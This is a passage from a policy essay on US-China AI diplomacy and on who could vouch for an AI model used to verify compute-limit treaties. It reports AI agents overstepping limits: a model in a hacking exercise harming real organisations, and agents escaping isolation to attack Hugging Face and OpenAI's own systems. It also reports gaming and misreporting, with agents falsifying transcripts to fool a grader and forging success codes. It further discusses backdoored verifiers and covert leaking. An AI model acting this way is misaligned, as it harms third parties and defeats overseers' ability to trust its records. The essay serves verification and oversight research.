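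A week later it was still unclear what would count as a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that this covered "any military decisions" and later any "major military operation", which are very different promises.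 He did not explain how either country could check that a human had been involved, which would be hard to do from outside. It is also unclear whether the new dialogue held the separate November session that both governments had promised.

The officials who spoke publicly about these talks work on trade and finance. AI scientists may have advised them, but there is little public evidence of it. By contrast, American and Soviet weapons specialists worked together for months on the two nuclear tests of 1988.

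### Testing and publishing together

Government institutes have tested AI models jointly, but the known examples are between friendly countries. In December 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. An international network of such institutes, which did not include China when it was founded, has also run a pilot exercise using British and Singaporean software. The testers were evaluating what a model could do, not checking whether a rival had kept a promise.

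Ordinary research is more open. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and Bucknall and colleagues report that it has stayed ahead since. Most American AI safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author. The figures leave out 2023 and 2024, when AI became a major issue between the two governments, because the data were incomplete.

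### What rivals could study together

Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of safety research two rivals could share at an acceptable risk. They considered four dangers. Sharing research might make AI more powerful everywhere, since some safety techniques also improve a model's performance. It might help the rival catch up, or expose other national secrets, such as weak points in computer networks. It might also give a dishonest partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

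They then applied these tests to four areas of research:

| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if both sides already know the claim | Possible, especially about hardware and data centres | Backdoors that fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Little direct risk, but states may push their own interests |
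| Shared infrastructure | Possible, probably small | Possible, but hard to hide | Depends on the system | High, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluation methods | Mostly indirect | Serious for some techniques | Serious for subjects such as cyberattacks | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

Verification rates well because it starts from a claim someone has already made. If a developer says it trained a model on a certain dataset, a verifier only has to confirm or refute that, while an evaluator might try to discover what the data were. A way to prove how much computing power a training run used probably would not help anyone build a better model.

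Evaluation is riskier because testers must get the best possible performance out of a model to see how dangerous it could be, and the techniques they use can also make it more useful. For instance, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some of their systems. A rival could copy such a technique immediately.

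The rating for verification applies only to research on methods. Two teams can design and publish a method without entering each other's buildings. Once they try it in a working data centre, the inspectors may learn about the hardware, its weaknesses and the security around it. Khariton, the Soviet weapons designer, saw much the same problem in letting foreigners near a warhead. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge the risk, and suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws in them. That should help against backdoors but would do little to limit what an inspector learns on site. Bucknall and colleagues also say that methods for verifying computer use are at an early stage.

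The study compares risks and does not measure the benefits of cooperation. Its 22 authors include Bengio, who takes part in the dialogues, and none of them lists a Chinese institution. Chinese scientists might have rated the dangers differently, particularly that of exposing data centres to foreign inspectors.

Still, the ranking helps in judging what the governments have chosen. The incident channel falls under protocols, one of the two easier areas, although according to the study the channel would need a common definition of an incident and rules on what to report to whom. Exchanging advice on testing models could extend into evaluation, one of the harder areas.

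### What keeps the scientists apart

The United States and China are both tightening export controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Bucknall and colleagues had suggested that countries might share a computing cluster for safety research, which such rules would presumably make harder for these two countries. China has proposed controls on 23 AI-related technologies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), though its ministries say that normal international exchanges could continue. University researchers typically have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and their own research subject against export rules.

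Visas can also be an obstacle. A US presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. Such a rule addresses a real risk of espionage, but it can also keep out the people a joint experiment needs. In the nuclear case, Soviet seismologists waited from 1986 until 1988 to work in Nevada.

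The companies' secrets may be harder to deal with. An inspector might need to see the records of a training run or the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and developers guard both closely. American officials have also accused Chinese companies of stealing AI technology, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions this dispute among the obstacles to the talks. An American president would have to persuade or compel private companies to admit Chinese inspectors, whereas Gorbachev could order his navy to let foreigners measure a warhead.

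The best-known scientists at the dialogues, Yao, Hinton and Bengio, do not control this information either. Their reputations can get them a hearing from governments, but none of them runs a company that trains the most advanced models. In 1992, by contrast, the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories could show each other round buildings they ran. A dialogue can propose a measurement, but it needs the heads of the leading AI companies, or engineers they have authorised, to carry it out.

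### Suspicion on both sides

Sceptics think that China wants these talks mainly for its own advantage. It gains most from an exchange of knowledge if it is behind, and it would also gain time if the United States slowed down. Trump has said that slower development would help China catch up. Past cooperation gives some support to the argument about knowledge. American companies' joint ventures gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost. Chinese companies and officials have also promoted favourable technical standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and then used them to impose requirements on foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues, who give both examples, consider such misuse of standards the exception.

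Chinese commentators are similarly suspicious of Washington. According to Asia Times (2026), they said the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage, and they expected more American controls to follow.

Former US officials have replied to the sceptics that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. This is reasonable, but China presumably gains similar insight into the United States. A better answer is that a self-interested partner can still provide good evidence. Gorbachev had political reasons for admitting American seismologists, but their recordings were still sound.

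This second answer works only when there are recordings or something like them. So far the AI talks have produced statements and a plan for alerts. If either government reported an incident, or reported none for a year, the other would have no agreed way to check. The sceptics may be wrong about China's motives, but the talks have produced nothing that would show this.

### Still no joint measurement

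An AI version of the 1986 stations might have American specialists measure how much computing power a Chinese data centre uses, while Chinese specialists do the same in the United States. Nothing the two governments announced between May and November 2026 provides for this, and they have not announced anything like the laboratory visits of 1992. The planned exchange on testing comes closest, but each side could describe its procedures without letting the other watch them in use.

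Some contacts may be secret, as the names of Los Alamos's Russian visitors were in 1992. If American and Chinese AI specialists have made similar visits, they have not yet given outsiders any data to examine. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and a trade truce still to settle.

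## Who could vouch for an AI system used as a verifier

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. The best evidence of compliance would be their data centres' records of what jobs the chips ran, how much electricity they drew and what data passed between them. Neither country would let foreign inspectors read these records, because they also show how its companies build their models. An AI system could read them instead, running on a sealed computer inside the host country's data centre and reporting to both governments only whether the host had kept the limit. Such an AI verifier would be an information barrier like the one around a warhead detector, but with a trained model in place of a simple calculation.

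Part of the job is arithmetic. If 100,000 chips can each do 10^15 calculations a second, and they run at 40 percent of capacity for 30 days (2.6 million seconds), they do

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,600,000 ≈ 10^26 calculations

A single training run of that size would break a limit of, say, 5 × 10^25. But the host could have used the same chips that month to answer customers' questions, which the agreement would presumably allow. The verifier has to interpret the logs to tell which happened, and a host that wanted to cheat would make its training run look like customer traffic.

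Before the two governments could act on the verdict, someone would have to vouch for five things:

- The copy running in the data centre is the one both sides agreed on.
- Training did not leave it with a hidden loyalty, or with a trigger that makes it misreport when a certain pattern turns up in the records.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer or with the records.
- The reports give away nothing except the verdict.
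- The model judges well, even when the people who wrote the records are trying to fool it.

The leak is probably the easiest of these to deal with. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information. A model secretly trained to leak a 128-bit encryption key through daily verdicts would need 128 days, and somebody would notice because it would have to accuse the host of cheating on about half of them. With monthly verdicts it would need more than ten years. The delay before an answer could also carry information, so the computer should release its verdicts at a fixed hour.

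### What a fingerprint can prove

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, and computers can copy it exactly. To check a copy, engineers use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code called a fingerprint. Changing a single number in the model produces a completely different fingerprint.

Inspectors of warhead detectors had to pick some devices at random and take them apart, because the host might have doctored a few. With an AI model, inspectors can compare the fingerprint of every copy, so sampling matters much less. They would still need to sample the computers, since a rigged computer could display the right fingerprint while running a different model. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, which adds no circuitry for a microscope to find.

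Matching fingerprints do not show that the original was sound. If the company that trained the model planted a trigger, every copy has it, so all the fingerprints match and taking ten copies apart reveals no more than taking one apart.

In 2026 it also became less clear that the fingerprints themselves were safe. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, another American AI developer, saying that researchers testing unreleased models had found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that secure internet traffic. The flaws are mathematical, not programming mistakes. They do not affect the "post-quantum" standards that NIST, the American standards agency, adopted to withstand future quantum computers. The statement names no algorithm. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that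 the companies will not publish their methods, and that two official American notices differed on how serious the threat was.

Neither company has said whether hash functions are affected, but there is good indirect reason to think they are not. One of NIST's post-quantum standards for digital signatures is built almost entirely from hash functions, including SHA-256, a natural choice for fingerprinting a model. A serious break of SHA-256 would very likely have affected that standard.

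This reassurance is incomplete, because a dishonest builder of a verifier would have an easier task than someone forging such a signature. The forger would roughly have to find a file that matches a given fingerprint, which takes about 2^256 attempts for SHA-256. The builder could prepare two models in advance, one clean and one not, and would only need them to have the same fingerprint, which takes about 2^128 attempts. A new weakness might help only with the builder's task, as happened with an older function, SHA-1. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, although nobody could match a fingerprint chosen beforehand.

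The attacks published earlier in the year did not threaten fingerprints. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) notes that the AES attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds and expects ciphers of this type to remain secure. Hash functions are closely related to these ciphers, but Aumasson made that prediction four months before the December announcement.

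The digital signatures that prove who issued a fingerprint may be at more risk. Delegations could avoid this by using the post-quantum standards, or by reading the fingerprint to each other in person. Chinese engineers would still have reason to worry, because the two companies told the US government what they had found and nobody told China. The two countries could address this worry by each choosing a hash function, unrelated to the other's, and fingerprinting the model with both, so that a forger would have to defeat both at once.

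### What tests can find in a trained model

A hidden loyalty or trigger is much harder to rule out. Testers usually give a model many cases and count its mistakes. If it gets 10,000 randomly chosen cases right, they can be 95 percent confident that it goes wrong in fewer than three in 10,000 cases of the same kind. But whoever plants a trigger will choose something that ordinary cases do not contain. If the trigger is a string of ten letters, for example, there are about 140 trillion possibilities, so 10,000 tests have practically no chance of including the right one.

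In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. An inspector should therefore insist on seeing the weights and training data, but failing to find a hidden goal does not prove that the model has none. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) conclude in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that methods for reading a model's internal workings cannot yet provide evidence that AI experts generally would accept as conclusive.

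Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned in March that this might weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for unwanted goals and behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

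In that report, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment (harmful goals) that affects their behaviour everywhere and has gone unnoticed. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, such as in response to a trigger, it claims only that the expected harm is low. It also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, in a section of less than a page. A company assessing its own models has some reason to treat this kind of sabotage as a side issue, but it would be the main concern with a verifier built by a rival.

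Even without a trigger, a model may behave well in one run and badly in the next. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Someone who ran the exercise only three times would have had about an even chance of missing this behaviour.

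The other way to catch a model misbehaving is to watch it work. Developers often have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text it writes as it plans them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. An AI verifier built in 2027 may therefore be harder to monitor than one built in 2025.

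### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Recent work by METR shows what an outside group can learn about a company's models and how much it can pass on. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it but did neither, and they say its comments did not change their conclusions.

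Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not sure its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

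The reviewers thus accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. This would do little to reassure a government choosing a verifier. A verifier has to be good enough to catch a clever cheat, and if a model is safe only because it is weak, the assurance no longer holds when a stronger one replaces it. The reviewers checked whether the report's evidence supported its claims, but they could not independently check the evidence, and their readers could not see the withheld examples.

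A separate METR team had much better access, including to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but raised a more specific disagreement, finding it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern, and the Russian and American weapons laboratories had similar ones. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for the most important evidence.

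METR's Ajeya Cotra had argued for a different standard in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra writes that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but as far as possible should not have to trust their judgement on difficult questions, and that evaluators should publish enough for readers to form their own view. This standard is very close to the condition that best separated sound findings from unsound ones in the nuclear cases and at Sverdlovsk.

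### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of OpenAI came closer to an inspection. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another during a hacking test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Cotra and a METR colleague worked with a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and the three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

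OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. It let them publish 30 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report had more than 100.

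Within these limits, OpenAI was forthcoming. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied more records after they asked how it had put together the first set and pointed out that it was incomplete. Like Hecker at the fuel pond, they learned more because they could ask for something their hosts had not prepared.

The most worrying finding for an AI verifier is that the agents looked for ways to change what the transcripts of their work showed, because they expected an automated grader to read them. They worked out how to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. About 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained some of this behavior, always on a small scale. OpenAI had not set up a grader to read the transcripts, so nobody knows whether the agents would have fooled one.

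An AI verifier would be in the same position as that grader. Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to falsify anything. A government could therefore hand over records in good faith that its own AI systems had altered, much as some Soviet officials may have believed the meat story about Sverdlovsk when they passed it on.

The agents also exposed a weakness that could affect fingerprints. The test used secret codes, produced with a keyed hash function, as proof of success. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the codes themselves without breaking the hash function, apparently because the test still used its default seed.

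The investigators also had far more text than people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The same pressure will affect anyone whose access depends on the host's goodwill.

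According to The Decoder, METR thinks later investigations should go further, with independent researchers trying to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's remedies address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

### The candidates

Judged by the conditions from the nuclear cases, none of the obvious candidates could vouch for a verifier alone.

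| Candidate | Access to weights and training records | Independence from the developer | Would the rival government believe them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Full | None | Only if they spoke against their employer |
| Rival laboratories | Little or none | High | Probably, if they came from its own country |
| Government institutes | Partial | Fairly high | Unlikely, outside an alliance |
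| Third-country scientists | Little or none | High | More likely than most |
| Independent evaluators | Growing | Disputed | Doubtful, if they came from the other side |

**The developer's own staff** know the model best, but even a company that wants to find its own mistakes can miss them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and reported three in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It deserves credit for publishing this, but staff noticed the missing transcripts only because they were assembling material for METR, an outside organization.

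**Rival laboratories** have the skill and a strong motive to find fault, but developers are especially reluctant to show them their weights. Cotra says that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very hard, socially and legally. Competitors can agree on an outside evaluator, though. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and all four companies took part. All four are American, so their participation does not show that a Chinese company would accept the same evaluator.

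**Government institutes** can be independent of companies. AISI published a report on the runs that went wrong, even though it also embarrassed the institute, which had deliberately left the internet connection on. But Britain is an American ally, and an American or Chinese institute would be vouching for its own government's compliance, which the other side would be right to discount.

**Third-country scientists** would be harder to accuse of taking sides. But few of them have worked on the strongest AI models, because a handful of American and Chinese companies build those. The American and Chinese governments might also be as unwilling to show these scientists secrets as Washington and Moscow were to show warhead designs to the IAEA. They would probably be more useful for guarding the sealed computer, keeping the seals and choosing parts at random than for judging the model.

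**Independent evaluators** have been gaining access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same use of its internal systems as its own risk team, with no veto over the risk analysis they publish (Akinai, 2026, in Japanese). Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time.

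These are good reasons not to rely on METR's word alone, though they matter less where it can publish its evidence. But even if none of METR's staff had a friend at Anthropic, Beijing would still be dealing with an American group inside an American company.

The most promising arrangement is probably for specialists from both countries to examine the same model separately, with the same access to its weights and training records. Each team would look for anything the other side might have planted, and each government would mainly have to trust its own people. A similar approach worked for the nuclear tests of 1988, when each side lowered its own cable into the ground.

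### Building a verifier together

The Los Alamos rule for warhead detectors required both sides to fully understand every part. A large AI model could not meet that rule because nobody fully understands such a model, not even the people who trained it.

The two countries could partly address the problem of trust by training a small, specialised model together from data and code that both had inspected. If the training were exactly repeatable, either side could run it again at home and compare the two models' digital fingerprints. A match would show that the model came from the agreed data and code, so any hidden trigger would have to be in them, where both sides could look for it. Exact repeatability is difficult because large groups of chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which produces tiny rounding differences. This would be easier with a small model, but such a model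 might also be easier to fool.

Each country could instead bring its own model. Both models would read the same records in the same sealed room, and both verdicts would be released. If they disagreed, people would have to investigate. Neither government would need to trust the other's model, and the host would only need to be sure that the visiting model leaked nothing. Each side could also use its own computers, connected to the other's only by optical fibre, with a splitter that gave both sides an identical copy of all the traffic. But each government could train its model to favour its own side. The verdicts would then always disagree, and diplomats would again have to resolve the dispute.

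Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, relies more on AI chips themselves. He considers building in mechanisms that would help show what the chips had been used for, with inspectors checking that nobody had removed or altered the mechanisms. He thinks the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed, provided engineers first develop secure, affordable methods that protect secrets.

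Baker also recommends starting early with an incomplete system. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all replaced weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range ones. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems, though cheating that succeeded would have gone unrecorded. The weaker systems they replaced repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites. An AI verifier would have the same weakness, because it can read records only from data centres it knows about.

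An inspection body could look for the others. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose one modelled on the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computer use would trigger an inspection automatically, because states are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector. The monitoring would supply evidence independent of the host's logs, such as high electricity consumption at a data centre whose chips were supposedly idle.

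The proposal draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution 47 percent of the time. These figures show which arrangements governments were willing to accept, but not which worked best. They also suggest that the United States and China would want to do the inspecting themselves if they made an agreement without other countries.

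Staffing would be difficult because AI companies most want to hire the same people who are best able to check a verifier. According to the same account, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, think there is a more basic problem than access or staff. Nuclear inspectors could settle many disputes by measuring something. For instance, two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, but only one was illegal, and inspectors could tell them apart by their neutrons. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will do harm or judge fairly.

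This is a strong objection to using an AI verifier for vague promises. No meter could show whether a country had kept its AI "under human control". Cotra makes a related complaint that companies' safety claims are too general to prove or disprove. The objection is weaker for a limit on computing power, because chips, hours and electricity can all be counted. A sensible agreement would rely on those counts wherever possible and use the model only for questions the counts could not settle, such as whether a particular job was training. Even then, two honest experts might read the same log differently, and they would have no sample of metal to send to a laboratory.

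AI also changes much faster than weapons do. The engineers at Sarov could spend years on their device because plutonium stayed the same. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the 1997 inspection procedures for chemical weapons still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July, almost four months earlier.

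Governments could keep the same verifier for years and test it thoroughly, since reading a log does not require the newest model. But the logs would come from data centres run with newer and more capable systems, some of which might be good at deceiving an older one. The verifier would therefore need upgrades, and each upgrade would require repeating at least part of the testing.

For the same reason, a good reputation may not last. Hecker could use what he learned about plutonium at Los Alamos to judge a sample at Yongbyon, because the metal behaves the same way in both places. A scientist who has correctly vouched for one AI model has shown honesty and sound methods, but the next model may have abilities that those methods cannot detect. Anthropic's risk report relies partly on experience with earlier models, but warns that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models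 get larger. An agreement could at least require that a scientist's endorsement name the exact fingerprint of the model it covers, so that nobody could quietly carry it over to the next version.
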